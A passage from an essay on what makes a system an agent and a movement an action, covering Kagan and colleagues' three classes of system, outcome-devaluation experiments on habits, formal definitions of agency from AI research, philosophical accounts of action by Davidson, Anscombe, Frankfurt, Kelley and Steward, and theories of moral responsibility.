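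Kagan and colleagues' Class I example is a switch that a clock turns on and off. If the gain is 2 when the switch is on and 0.5 when it is off, an input of 3 produces 6 or 1.5 and leaves no trace. Anyone who knows the gain can recover the 3 by dividing the output by it. They also put simple reflexes in this class. A stretch reflex whose strength depends on what the person is preparing to do could still fit if the preparation sets the gain before the jolt arrives.

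The Class II example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received. Its resistance falls from a high value to a low one as an internal state, η, rises from 0 to 1. With made-up limits of 100 and 10 ohms, 10 volts drives a current of 0.1 amps when η is 0. If the voltage stays on until η reaches 0.5, the resistance falls to 55 ohms and the same 10 volts drives about 0.18 amps. When the voltage stops, η decays. The same input produces different outputs at different times, but the formula connecting input to output stays the same.

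The Class III example is a memristor with an adjustable front end, which Kagan and colleagues simulate and call a memristive bioreceptor. Before a signal, u, reaches the memristor, the circuit multiplies it by a gain, A, and adds a bias, b. Both drift according to the circuit's recent activity. The bias, for instance, changes at a rate γ × (target − recent average of η). If γ is 0.1, the target is 0.5 and the average has been stuck at 0.3, the bias rises by 0.02 volts a second, and ten seconds later an identical signal reaches the memristor 0.2 volts higher. (In the general equation the output rewrites the transformation. In this circuit, strictly, averages of the internal state do.)

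An outside observer could tell the three systems apart by their behavior. When Kagan and colleagues fed each simulated system a smooth wave and plotted output against input, the switch produced two straight lines, the plain memristor traced the same loop over and over, and the bioreceptor traced a loop that slowly shifted and changed shape.

Block's machine appears to belong in Class II. It keeps track of the conversation so far, but nothing in the conversation alters its list or the way it searches. A table with 10²³⁵ branches therefore ranks below a circuit that a few equations can describe, as it should in a theory based on organisation. The agreement with Block is limited, though. Kagan and colleagues warn that behaviour can mislead about what is happening inside, but their plots record only inputs and outputs, so a big enough look-up table could reproduce the bioreceptor's drifting loop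 in any test of fixed length and precision.

The top class, Class III, is also very easy to reach. It includes the bioreceptor, which adjusts its own sensitivity somewhat as a nerve cell does but, according to its designers, does not learn. It also includes biological neural networks and some artificial ones, though language models are harder to place. Kagan and colleagues treat Class III as necessary for agency but not sufficient, so their view does not imply that people can blame a Class III circuit for what it does. They also deny that even Class III agency necessarily gives a system moral status, which they think generally requires consciousness.

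Thermostats raise a different problem. The paper lists the classical on/off thermostat in Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" for any control that switches fully on or fully off. Kagan and colleagues may have in mind a thermostat that starts heating at 18 degrees and stops at 20. At 19 degrees its output depends on whether it was already heating, so it has one bit of memory. But a simpler thermostat with a single threshold does not fit Class I well either. A Class I system should preserve its input, and nobody can work out a room's temperature from knowing that the heating is on. The simulated switch avoids this problem only because it is operated by a clock rather than by temperature.

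### Pellets the rat no longer wants

A rat may press a lever because it wants food, or out of habit when it sees the lever. The movement can be the same, and the rat's brain is in Class III either way. In the early 1980s the psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed the outcome-devaluation test to distinguish the two. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure.

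1. Train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, spoil the pellets for the rat. Either let it eat as many as it likes, or make eating them coincide with nausea, which lithium chloride causes.
3. Put the rat back with the lever, deliver no food at all, and count how often it presses.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want than for food they still want. To do this, a rat has to represent pressing the lever as producing the food, and it has to decide whether to press based on how much it now values that food. Behaviour that meets both conditions is under goal-directed control.

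The last step has to be run without food. If the lever still delivered pellets, each press would be followed by something unpleasant, and a rat that didn't know what the lever did could gradually learn to leave it alone. Without food, the rat has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions, that this lever produces pellets and that pellets are now nasty.

Adams reported in 1982 that after longer training, rats keep pressing the lever for pellets they no longer want. Standing in front of the lever is enough to make them press. The pressing has become a habit, which is learned behaviour that a stimulus triggers even when the animal no longer wants the outcome. The digger wasp's repeated trips into her burrow look similar, but moving her cricket could not show whether they were a habit in this sense.

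The overtrained rat is a better test of the threshold claim than the frog or the wasp, because it allows a comparison within one kind of animal doing one kind of thing. Extra practice does not give a rat a noticeably simpler brain, but it seems to change which part of the brain controls the behaviour. De Wit and colleagues cite experiments in which damage to different parts of rats' brains affected habits and goal-directed behaviour separately. In people, stronger connections between the caudate (a structure deep in the brain) and part of the prefrontal cortex went with better performance on a related task, while stronger connections between the nearby posterior putamen and the premotor cortex went with worse performance. Any difference in complexity here would be a difference in organisation.

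Goal-directed control may still not be the difference that matters morally. Nobody blames a rat for pressing a lever, however much it wants the pellet, so such control can't be enough for moral agency. It may not be necessary at the moment of acting either. Suppose a driver swears at slow cyclists purely out of habit, and one day does it with her small son in the car, when she very much wants not to offend anyone. Many people would blame her anyway, perhaps for letting the habit form. But the test does detect something that a knee jerk lacks, and because it doesn't require asking the subject questions, it is useful with very young children as well as rats.

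Habits have been harder to produce in adult humans. In a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, 31 people pressed keys for two kinds of snack, some training for one day and others for three. Each person then ate their fill of one snack. As expected, those who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for it. De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits through longer training, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment, and failed every time.

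One of the five experiments used electric shocks. A square on the left or right of a screen warned 74 students that a shock was coming to that wrist, and pressing the pedal on the same side prevented it. Some students had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist and told the students so. Continuing to press the pedal for that wrist would have been a sign of habit, but the students with more practice did not show stronger habits than the others.

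These failures do not show that people lack habits, since thirty-three trials is very little practice compared with years of biting one's nails. But they do make it harder to interpret the result when someone does badly on the test, because the cause can be either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. For example, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for outcomes that no longer matter. De Wit and colleagues think their results fit the suggestion that this reflects poor goal-directed control rather than overactive habits.

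Some later attempts have gone better. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) moved the training into a game on people's phones and found that longer training reduced sensitivity to devaluation. The more engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had more practice and won more rewards. This may help explain the earlier failures, since people who are paying attention to an experiment may be less likely to show habits. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responding within about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude around half the participants from one version and 30 per cent from another, and they have not yet checked their task against other measures of habit. The distinction between habit and goal-directed control seems secure, but it is much less certain how readily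 practice turns goal-directed behaviour into habit in people.

### Tests for having a goal

Outcome devaluation needs a subject that can go off its food. Computer scientists have looked for definitions that apply to anything with inputs and outputs. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's idea that we can predict a thing either from its physical workings or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They turn this into a contest between two kinds of description. A "device" description states which output follows which input, and an "agent" description states a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well. If both start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

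P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where each M is the probability that descriptions of that kind, averaged together, assign to what the system actually did.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle could react only to its last move and what was in front of it. Treated as an agent, it could be heading for any of the balloons and could sometimes make mistakes.

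- When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description won by more than 200 million to one.
- When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description won by about 900 to one.
- When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon by a route that needed only 36, it still counted as an agent.
- When it turned at every wall, it counted as a device, although an observer might have said that it wanted to avoid walls.
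- When it moved at random, neither description fitted well, and it came out 92 per cent likely to be a device.

So under this method, unlike a count of complexity, noise doesn't count in a system's favor. The method also explains why thermostats are hard to classify. Orseau and colleagues say a thermostat is on a "knife edge" because the descriptions "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

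In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a method like this considers only what a system does, not what it would do if things were different. A rock may happen to be the right size and shape to block a pipe, but it would not change shape if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their way of acting if their actions influenced the world differently.

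Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1), which is 70 per cent. If it heads left, its chance is 30 per cent. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns this, a mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left. If instead the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, it should aim left in order to slide right.

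A further experiment shows that the mouse cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice. Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such interventions will correctly identify the decisions and goals in a system, but only under strong assumptions, including that every agent always responds in the best way available.

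This is close to outcome devaluation, except that Kenton and colleagues let the mouse discover the change through repeated trials. An overtrained rat could probably do that too, since it would eventually stop pressing a lever that kept delivering nauseating pellets. So the rat could count as an agent on their definition even though its lever-pressing counts as a habit on Adams and Dickinson's test, which withholds food to prevent that kind of learning. Kenton and colleagues' definition covers systems that adjust to consequences, including by trial and error, whereas outcome devaluation tests whether behaviour depends on what the animal already expects and wants.

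The formal definitions also conflict over a network trained to play the board game Go that no longer learns. Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for describing it as an agent, because its workings are a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers and its goal is to win at Go. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the network is generally not an agent, because it would keep playing the same way if its moves had different effects, but the training process that produced it is an agent. Similarly, the thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of their definition, which it calls "functional agency", and notes that the conditions for AI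 agency are generally looser than those for human agency.

### Who draws the boundary

If the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its designers, then whether it is an agent depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency in general depends on such choices. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work and argue that applying any of them first requires a choice that the system itself does not determine.

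An agent needs a boundary, but the boundary of a person feeling their way with a stick could be at the hand or at the tip of the stick. An agent must also be the source of its own actions, and Abel and colleagues quote Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that their method finds agents relative to a choice of variables. An agent needs a goal too, but anything with an output has one if the standard for having a goal is loose enough. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Finally, an agent has to adapt. A rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

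Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. Even if a rock could have a goal under an absurd enough definition, it doesn't follow that every definition is equally good. They accept that some choices may be more useful, for example because they lead to better predictions, but they leave open how anyone should choose.

Kagan and colleagues object in a footnote that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system, and therefore not objective. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but once everyone agrees to measure it relative to the road, a car's speed is a matter of fact. The real difficulty is that people arguing about agency may not have a frame as obvious as the road to agree on.

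The three classes have the same problem. Kagan and colleagues keep the memristor in Class II, even though its resistance changes, because the formula governing the change is fixed. But fixed formulas also govern the gain and bias of the bioreceptor. If we count the gain and bias as more internal state, the bioreceptor can move down to Class II. The plain memristor can also move up if we count its resistance as part of the transformation, since its output, the current, helps to change the resistance. Both moves leave the circuits unchanged and shift only the line between a system's state and its rule.

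People also choose frames when they assign blame, usually without noticing. If a thermostat dangerously overheats a nursery, the parents complain to the manufacturer, whose engineers would have designed it differently if they had known what it would do. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a frame that includes the engineers contains an agent, and a frame limited to the thermostat does not. The definition does not determine which frame to use, and the parents choose the one that includes the engineers because they want an answer from somebody.

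## What makes a movement an action

Creatures with goals also make movements that don't serve those goals. A rat pressing a lever for food may shiver, and a driver may sneeze at the wheel. So philosophers of action ask what makes a movement an action, as well as which creatures are agents. If actions required a complicated mechanism, that would explain at least part of the difference between an insult and a knee jerk.

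### The right causes in the wrong way

In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson revived the view that people's reasons cause their actions, which philosophers at the time widely rejected. Davidson (2001) recalls one of their main arguments in *Essays on Actions and Events*. They argued that causes depend on general laws, which people learn from repeated experience, but that we can usually tell why someone did something without knowing any such law. Davidson agreed that explaining an action doesn't require a law, but denied that this ruled out causes.

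In his example, a man flips a switch to light a room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson treats this as one action with several descriptions. It is intentional under the description "flipping the switch" but not under "alerting the prowler". Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, sets out the conditions behind this verdict. An action is intentional under a description only if

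1. the agent has a favourable attitude, which can be anything from an urge to a moral principle, towards actions of some kind,
2. the agent believes that this action, under that description, is of that kind, and
3. the attitude and belief cause the action.

The man wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it, but he has no such desire and belief about the prowler. Davidson needed the third condition because people can have a reason that plays no part in what they do. A woman might want to annoy her brother and know that whistling annoys him, yet whistle only because she is cheerful.

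This account requires a mechanism with states that are about something, and their content has to fit the action. For the man to flip the switch intentionally under that description, he must have a belief about flipping the switch. A belief that turning on the light will brighten the room is not enough. In the knee-jerk reflex, no state between the tap of the doctor's hammer and the patient's kick has this sort of content.

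In 1973 Davidson described a case in which meeting all three conditions is not enough. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen and the man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement and gave him a reason for it, but he did not drop the man intentionally.

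Di Nucci mentions a second case, in which a gunman misses his enemy but wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample her to death. The gunman fired on purpose, and the causal chain went wrong only afterwards. The climber's case threatens the account of action itself because the chain goes wrong earlier, between his mental state and the movement of his hand.

An obvious repair is to require that the desire and belief cause the movement in the right way, but nobody has found an agreed account of the right way that doesn't already rely on the idea of someone acting. Davidson originally hoped for a full set of sufficient conditions, but later acknowledged that his 1973 essay contradicted that hope. Others have added that a plan must guide the movement throughout. Di Nucci thinks such repairs fail, and that the examples are convincing because the climber and the gunman lack control over what happens.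 He admits that an intuition about control does not by itself prove that a theory of action must mention control.

The climber is also a problem for anyone who thinks the amount of complexity matters. A second climber could have the same wish and belief but open his hand on purpose. The two men differ in how the wish leads to the hand opening, though their brains could be equally complicated and the nervous man may even have more steps between his wish and his movement.

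### Having an answer to "Why?"

The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had taken a different approach in *Intention* (1957). In her account, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. The question still applies if the person answers "No particular reason", but not if he answers "I wasn't aware I was doing that" or gives only a cause. Someone who knocks over a cup because a face at the window made him jump can explain what happened, but he has no reason to offer.

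Asked why his eyelid moved, the boy who winked can answer that he was making fun of his friend, while the boy who twitched may not have noticed the movement. The climber can say that his hands shook, but that is only a cause, like the face at the window that made someone jump, and not a reason for letting go. By Anscombe's test, therefore, the climber did not let go intentionally, which is the right result, and the test reaches it without specifying how reasons cause movements.

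Anscombe's best-known example is a man moving his arm up and down. He does it to work a pump, he works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and he fills the tank to poison the people inside. Each answer to "Why?" gives a further purpose, and he knows that he is pumping without having to watch himself do it. So this account requires an agent organised in such a way that it understands, while acting, how one thing it does serves another.

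A post on Leiter Reports (2011), a philosophy blog, contrasts Anscombe's account of action with Davidson's. For Davidson, beliefs and desires move the fingers, the fingers move the switch, and the switch turns on the light. For Anscombe, acting is exercising a power to move one's body directly, and the action can extend beyond the body.

Hidden motives are a problem for the test. Suppose a woman subconsciously sabotages a friendship by cancelling every meeting. If asked why she is sabotaging it, she will sincerely deny that she is. Kelley thinks that if the motive is really hers, the sabotage can be an action, though probably not an intentional one. If so, Anscombe's question identifies intentional actions but leaves out some others.

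### Guiding a movement while it happens

In 1978 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that causal theories are wrong to distinguish actions from other movements by what happens beforehand. A movement is an action, he claimed, if the agent guides it as it happens, whatever caused it. The agent can guide it without doing anything. Frankfurt imagines a driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction and so never adjusts them. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to intervene. Di Nucci sees an advantage in this passive control, since explaining action by control would be circular if controlling were always itself an action.

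Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when a mechanism is in place to compensate for interference and that mechanism is independent of whatever caused the interference. But purposive behaviour is not always action. Carter, discussing Frankfurt, gives the example of a pupil that dilates as the light fades. The dilation adjusts to the light and serves a purpose, but the person doesn't guide it. Action therefore requires a mechanism that corrects errors, and its corrections have to count as the agent's own.

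Frankfurt did not think a movement had to involve reflective thought to be an action. A spider walking along the ground moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls them to produce the same pattern, the legs move but the spider does not move them. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of teaching slides, quotes his claim that this contrast and the corresponding one in humans "are the same". It follows that an account of action cannot rely on higher faculties, or on any concept that does not apply to spiders.

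*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we are sure that spiders don't have intentions. If they do, Davidson's followers could accept the spider as an agent too. Frankfurt could answer that we can tell the walking spider from the puppet without settling that question, which suggests that we don't rely on intention to tell them apart.

Frankfurt has more difficulty saying what makes guidance the agent's own. When the brainless frog wiped acid off a leg that someone was holding at an odd angle, it seemed to be compensating for interference. But it is unclear whether the frog guided its leg or a mechanism in its spinal cord did, as a mechanism guides the pupil. Kelley suggests that guidance is the agent's when one of the agent's aims directs it, and thinks Frankfurt's theory suffers from leaving this out. Other philosophers have since extended the theory to passive, automatic and habitual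 actions. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds problems with earlier versions and recommends going back to Anscombe.

### Three conditions for control

Kelley defends a broader theory, in which an action is a movement the agent controls. "Movement" here includes purely mental changes. Control has three conditions.

- **Aim.** During the movement, the agent represents it as something to bring about. The representation can be unconscious, but it must belong to the agent and not merely to some subsystem.
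- **Modal condition.** The match between aim and movement is not luck. They would still have matched if the circumstances, or the aim itself, had been slightly different.
- **Explanatory condition.** The aim helps to explain why the movement reliably turns out as it does. The rest of the explanation lies mostly in the agent's own mind and body, or in outside things that the agent is using as means.

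The wink meets all three. The boy aimed to close his right eye. He would still have closed it in slightly brighter light, and he would have closed the left one instead if he had aimed to. His aim was also part of why the lid came down.

The twitch fails the first condition because he was not aiming at anything. If he happens to decide to wink at the moment his eyelid twitches, he has an aim, but the movement matches it only by luck. His right eyelid would have twitched even if he had decided to wink with his left eye.

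The blink at a puff of air shows why the explanatory condition is necessary. Suppose the boy sees the puff coming and wants to blink. His eye will reliably close, so he has an aim and his movement matches it. But his wanting to blink plays no part in making the eye close.

Kelley describes a case in which you decide to kick, and a doctor who can read minds notices this and taps your knee with a hammer to fulfil your intention. Your intention is part of the explanation of the kick, because the doctor was responding to it, but only the doctor controls the kick. If you had known about the doctor's ability and formed the intention to get the doctor to tap your knee, you would both have controlled the kick.

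Control comes in degrees. A gymnast gains more of it by practising a backflip. It also varies along several dimensions, since there are different kinds of aim, protection from luck, and explanation. Kelley compares two basketball players. One makes her free throws indoors or outdoors, fresh or tired. The other scores only in very precise conditions, but can then choose to put the ball straight through the hoop or bounce it in off the backboard. Both have a good deal of control, but of different kinds, so ranking them on a single scale would be a mistake.

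This lets Kelley treat the rival theories as descriptions of different kinds of control. Davidson's causal theory picks out movements that vary with the content of the agent's beliefs and desires, while Frankfurt's picks out movements that survive interference. Kelley then concludes, surprisingly, that the climber had slight control over the drop. He would have lost his nerve in a range of similar situations, so the fall was not a complete fluke. Whether that makes it an action depends on how much control an action needs, which Kelley does not specify. Many people will prefer to say that the climber had no control, and for them Kelley offers a stricter version that requires "the right sort of facts" about his mind and body. But that brings back Davidson's problem of specifying the right sort.

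Whether a person controls an action also depends on how the action is described. Someone who unintentionally insults a friend controls the action described as "saying those words", but not as "insulting a friend". This distinction is worth considering before blaming anyone for an insult.

Kelley says that reflexes are not actions because they involve no aim. That is true of the knee jerk but less clearly true of the long-latency stretch reflex, which may show a little control because its size depends partly on whether people intend to resist the stretch. Kelley also leaves open what makes an aim belong to the agent, and without an answer, the frog's wiping leg is hard to classify.

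### Animals that settle things

Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, objects to analyzing actions as combinations of beliefs, desires and movements. She argues that my desires and intentions causing my arm to rise isn't the same as my raising it, because my desires are not me, and I would be only the place where these events happened.

In Steward's view, agency belongs to whole animals. An animal has the power to make a movement or not to make it, and by acting it settles which happens. In *Action as Downward Causation*, Steward (2017) contrasts animals with a piece of potassium dropped in water. The potassium darts about and catches fire, but it settles none of this, because its properties and surroundings fix everything it does.

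For a movement to be an action, Steward requires only that the animal could have avoided it under some description. The animal doesn't have to be free of its instincts. A bored cat may be unable to resist stalking a mouse, but it can go round either side of an obstacle, and pause or not. A hungry dog may be bound to eat, but not to chew each mouthful a certain number of times. These details must still be open when the animal acts, which is why Steward's view conflicts with determinism.

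Steward thinks action evolved because animals needed something to coordinate their subsystems on the spot, and that the whole animal does this. A swimmer can stroke and breathe out of habit, for example, but also has to turn at the wall, overtake a slower swimmer, stop to greet a friend, and get out if the fire alarm sounds. Steward appeals to biological complexity to make her view credible. Cells form tissues, tissues form organs, and organs form systems, and at each level the larger unit constrains what goes on inside the smaller ones.

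The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a well-known objection to the idea that wholes influence their parts. If a whole depends on the arrangement of its parts, why don't the parts produce all of its effects? Steward replies that to type a paragraph, her knowledge of English, the positions of eight fingers, her balance and her eyes must be coordinated at the same moment. A neuron-by-neuron history might explain each of these, but it would leave their occurring together as a huge coincidence. She thinks only a higher-level system, whose function is to organise the others, can explain why they occur together.

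But coordination does not require anything to be left open. A conductor is the reason the violins come in together, even if earlier events fixed every movement of the baton. Leaving the details open is not enough either. Steward herself says that the moment when a radioactive atom emits a particle appears to be random, and no one settles that. She needs to distinguish a dog's settling how often it chews from the number of chews simply being undetermined. She would say that the dog as a whole controls its chewing, but that kind of control is what we wanted explained, and "settling" so far seems only to name it. Steward does not try to define action, since she doubts that anyone can, and she concedes that her account of top-down influence needs more elaboration.

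### A brake, an itch and a sneeze

On all five accounts, the wink is an action and the twitch is not, so easy cases do little to show how the accounts differ. The table applies the accounts to three harder cases.

| Account | Trained braking | Absent-minded scratching | Holding back a sneeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Action, if noticing the danger causes it in the right way | Action only if there is an unnoticed belief and desire | Action |
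| Anscombe | Intentional | Not intentional until the person notices | Intentional |
| Frankfurt | Action, if the driver can still correct it | Probably an action | Action |
| Kelley | Action | Depends on whose aim it is | Action |
| Steward | Action, if some detail is open | Action | Action, if it involves effort |

A child runs into the road, and an experienced driver brakes before she has had time to think. Davidson can say that she wants to avoid the child and believes that braking will do it. She need not have deliberated, since noticing the child can be the cause. But as a passenger, the same woman may stamp on the floor where there is no pedal, though she doesn't believe this will stop the car. If training alone moves her foot then, it may also be what moves it when she is driving, even though she has the relevant belief and desire. The test that separates habit from goal-directed control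 addresses the same doubt.

The other accounts use different tests. Anscombe would count the braking as an action because the driver, if asked why she braked, can say that a child ran out. For Frankfurt, it would depend on whether she could ease off if the wheels started to skid. Kelley would count the movement if a representation of it in her motor system served her aim of driving safely, even if she never thought about her foot. Steward could count it even if she had no choice about braking, as long as she could have pressed a little harder or a moment later.

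The accounts disagree more sharply about scratching. Suppose a man absorbed in a book is scratching his neck and, when asked why, says he hadn't realised he was. By Anscombe's test, he was not scratching intentionally, but he is if he then carries on because it itches. Davidson could say that the man unconsciously wanted relief and unconsciously believed scratching would bring it. Steward thinks this forces the facts to fit the theory, especially for movements people make for no reason, such as jiggling a foot. She counts these as actions without looking for a belief behind them.

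Frankfurt can point out that the man's fingers follow the itch and work around his collar, but the frog's foot also found the acid. Kelley says that whether fidgeting is an action depends on the psychology behind it, and on whether its unconscious aims belong to the person. It seems right to investigate this, but it means we cannot yet use the theory to determine whether the man is doing anything.

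In the third case, a woman at a concert feels a sneeze coming and presses a finger under her nose until it passes. The sneeze would have been a reflex, but holding it back is an action on all five accounts. She wants to avoid disturbing the music and believes that pressing will help, and she can say so if asked. If she stopped the sneeze by effort alone, an observer might see nothing. Kelley's account can allow for this because it includes purely mental movements. Steward does not count omissions as exercises of agency, but the woman is actively resisting the sneeze, not just failing to sneeze.

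A person who fails to hold back a sneeze may still manage to turn her head and muffle it. She then controls where the sneeze goes and how loud it is, though not whether it happens. Our complaints tend to be about what people can control. We don't usually hold it against people that they sneezed, but we might if they made no attempt to turn away.

### Why simple animals qualify

Davidson's account probably requires the most sophisticated mental contents, because an agent needs beliefs about its own actions under particular descriptions. Davidson argued elsewhere that a creature without language has no beliefs, which would mean that no nonhuman animal acts. Anscombe's test seems less demanding, because it can apply to creatures that cannot answer questions. She noted that we naturally ask why a cat is crouching and reply that it is stalking a bird, even though the cat cannot tell us so.

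Frankfurt requires only a mechanism that corrects errors on the creature's behalf. Kelley does not require correction, since a frog that flicks its tongue at a fly is acting even though it cannot adjust the tongue on the way. He does require a representation of the goal, which excludes a sunflower turning towards the sun. Steward comes closest to setting a threshold of complexity. She describes it as fairly low, is certain that dogs, horses and dolphins are above it, and leaves open how far down it lies. Even so, she explains action by the way a living body is organised into levels.

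Each of the five accounts requires the parts behind an action to be connected in a certain way, and none supports the idea that having enough parts is sufficient. Several of these arrangements are probably common among animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats the purposeful activity of Frankfurt's spider as one of several levels of action.

These accounts count a movement as an action if it comes from the creature in the right way. A creature can meet that condition without understanding why anyone might object to what it does, so some agents on these accounts are creatures nobody would blame. When a puppy chews a favourite slipper, Steward says, the owner may punish him to stop him doing it again, but surely doesn't think him morally responsible. The puppy may have aimed at the slipper, guided his jaws and settled where to bite first without any idea that slippers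 belong to people.

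## What moral assessment requires beyond action

A cat that catches a mouse will often let it run, catch it again and bat it about before killing it. On most accounts of action the cat is acting, just as Frankfurt's spider is when it walks. If a man treated a mouse this way, people would call him cruel and might ask him what he thought he was doing, but hardly anyone would ask a cat that question.

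In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) imagines that Tommy has destroyed Marvin's house. Whether Tommy did wrong, and whether Tommy is responsible, depends partly on whether Tommy is a strong gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. Semler also distinguishes "deontic" moral agents, which can act wrongly, from "responsible" moral agents, the only ones it makes sense to hold responsible for what they do.

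### Expressing oneself and answering for it

The American philosopher Gary Watson argued in 1996 that responsibility has two faces, attributability and accountability. In one of his examples, a woman betrays her own ideals by choosing a dull but secure occupation over a riskier one that might have enriched her life. People who think this cowardly are judging her as well as the choice, because it shows what she is prepared to settle for. The choice is attributable to her in this sense, but she isn't accountable to them for it, and it would be presumptuous of them to demand an apology.

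Accountability involves demands from other people, and often penalties, so it raises a question of fairness that attributability does not. It seems unfair to penalise someone who had no reasonable chance to avoid the penalty, but it isn't obviously unfair to think a coward cowardly, even if he could never have been brave.

David Shoemaker later divided responsibility further, treating answerability (being open to a request for one's reasons) as a separate kind. He matched each kind with its own emotions, including disdain for someone's character, regret over a poor judgement, and anger at a failure to take other people seriously. Suppose a cruel man can explain his reasons well but has no way of seeing why anyone else's interests should count. Disdain for him might be fitting, but anger might be pointless, because he can't understand what the angry person is demanding of him.

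The cat's treatment of the mouse, unlike a knee jerk, probably expresses something about its temperament, since some cats hunt more keenly than others. Watson had more than temperament in mind. People have views about which of their wants are worth having, and their conduct is attributable to them when it reflects those views. A cat probably has no view on whether tormenting mice is worthwhile, and it can't understand a complaint on the mouse's behalf. So it is not accountable, and its conduct is attributable to it only in a thin sense that requires character but not views about what is worth wanting.

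### Resentment and its limits

In a 1962 lecture, the philosopher P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through the emotions people feel when others treat them well or badly. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I have reason to resent him only if he did it out of contempt. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar emotions *reactive attitudes*. They are responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show in their actions.

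Strawson noticed that people give up resentment for two different kinds of reason. Some, such as "He didn't see your hand", change our view of the act, but we could still resent the man on another occasion. Others, such as "He's only a small child" or "He is severely deluded", change our view of the person. We may then take what Strawson called the objective attitude, treating him as someone to manage, train or cure, much as most people treat a cat that scratches.

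On a strong reading of Strawson, to be responsible is to be someone towards whom people have attitudes such as resentment. Social practice would then determine who is responsible, and it has sometimes given strange results. In 1386 a court in Falaise, in Normandy, had a sow hanged for killing a child. If practice alone settled the matter, we could not say the court was mistaken about the sow. A follower of Strawson can reply that resentment is a response to ill will and the sow had none, so the court went wrong by the standards of the attitude it was acting on. This is a good reply, but it makes the sow's responsibility depend partly on what goes on inside the sow.

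Emotions may not be essential either. The philosopher Alfred Mele asked about an isolated community of beings who have no emotions, and so never resent anybody, but who want others to do well and have beliefs about what they morally ought to do. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) responded by contrasting Strawson's approach with a "ledger" view, on which someone is responsible if judgements of right and wrong can properly apply to him, as if to a moral account in his name. Mele's beings might well qualify on the ledger view. Fischer and Ravizza adopt Strawson's approach only as a working hypothesis, because they are mainly interested in what a person has to be like for either emotional responses such as resentment or moral judgements to be appropriate.

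### Judging the mechanism that produced the act

The theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in a 1998 book is the most direct competitor to the threshold claim, because they also assess the mechanism behind an act, but by how it responds to reasons rather than how complex it is. By "mechanism" they mean the process that leads to an action, such as deliberation, not a list of working parts.

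Fischer and Ravizza hold that moral responsibility requires *guidance control*. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) explains that, on this account, an agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

1. **Ownership.** The mechanism is the agent's own.
2. **Regular receptivity.** There are possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason. These situations form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral ones.
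3. **Weak reactivity.** In at least one such situation, the agent also does otherwise, for that reason. The reason need not be moral.

Whether a person is responsible for an action depends partly on the pattern of reasons they would recognise for acting otherwise. Suppose you pay $50 to hear the Los Angeles Philharmonic. You would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy the ticket, which shows some receptivity to reasons. But if you would not have recognised a price of $6 million as a sufficient reason, and could not explain the difference, Todd and Tognazzini think you aren't responsible for buying the ticket.

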